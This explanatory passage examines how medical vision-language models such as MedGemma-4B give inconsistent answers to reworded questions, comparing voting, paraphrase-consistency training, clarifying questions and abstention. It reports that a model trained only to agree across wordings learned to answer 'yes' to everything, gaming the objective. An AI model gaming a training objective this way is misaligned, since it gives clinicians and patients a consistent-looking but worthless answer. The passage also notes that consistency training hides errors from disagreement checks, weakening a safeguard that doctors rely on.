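The benefit of a majority vote over several wordings of a question depends on how the errors are distributed. If each of five wordings had an independent 80% chance of a correct answer, the majority would be right 94% of the time. With a 40% chance for each wording, the majority would be right only 32% of the time, so voting would make the model wrong more often on hard cases. Real errors aren't independent. Alkaeed and colleagues found that changed answers clustered on certain questions, so voting would mostly affect those and wouldn't correct the questions that a model gets wrong in every wording.

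The result also depends on how the answers are combined. For the two questions about pleural fluid, voting produces a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives 67% for "yes". Averaging the log-odds gives 98%, because one very confident answer outweighs a doubtful one.

Asking a question in five wordings, with five runs each, takes 25 times the computation of a single answer. The software also has to paraphrase the question without changing its meaning, which is risky when the question contains a negation.

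### Training on paraphrases

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to every wording of a question, rather than combining answers afterwards. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, researchers did this with MedGemma-4B by adding components amounting to 0.1% of the model's parameters and training only those on pairs of equivalent questions about chest X-rays.

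They first penalised only disagreement between the two answers. The model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which is perfectly consistent and no better than guessing. They then used a combined penalty:

loss = disagreement between the two answers + λ × error of both answers

The number λ sets how much correctness counts. This penalty reduced the flip rate from 14.6% to 4.4%, as described earlier, with little change in accuracy. The benefit carried over to another hospital's images, though it was smaller there. On 250 questions from a Spanish X-ray collection, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. In their benchmark paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the adapted model was more accurate and more consistent than MedGemma-27B, which is about seven times as large.

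The main result may somewhat overstate how much retraining helps. According to one passage in the paper, the researchers chose their evaluation pairs because the original model was nearly undecided on them. Almost any retrained model would be less evenly balanced on such pairs than the original, and would flip less often for that reason alone.

The training pairs also need careful checking. "Is there an effusion?" and "Is there a new effusion?" are worded similarly but have different correct answers for a patient with a long-standing effusion. A model trained to treat them as equivalent would learn to ignore the word "new", which matters to the doctor.

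### Asking questions and withholding answers

Sometimes an answer varies because the message leaves out something important, and the best response is to ask for it. For example, asking a patient with diabetes for a glucose reading may remove the need to guess whether to recommend the emergency department or an appointment. OpenAI's rerun of the ChatGPT Health test suggests that models can ask such questions, but the Oxford trial gives reason to doubt that conversation alone leads to better decisions.

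A model can also abstain, passing the case to a clinician when different wordings produce different answers. In the earlier example, the model answers 100 yes/no questions in two wordings and gets 90 right in each. If the errors are independent, the two answers agree on 82 questions, of which 81 are right. Abstaining on the other 18 raises accuracy from 90% to about 99% on the questions that remain. If the model gets the same 10 questions wrong in both wordings, the answers always agree, so the model never abstains and accuracy stays at 90%.

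Consistency training weakens the safeguard of asking a question in two wordings and flagging answers that disagree. Before training, MedGemma-4B got 25 of the 158 questions wrong and changed its answer on 23, so disagreement could have flagged at most 23 of the errors. After training, it got 28 wrong and changed its answer on only 7, so at least 21 wrong answers would have reached the doctor unflagged.

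Abstention also shifts work to clinicians and delays advice for some patients. The delays would most often affect people whose messages produce the least stable answers. A hospital that uses abstention therefore needs staff ready to take those cases, and should check which patients the model refers to them.
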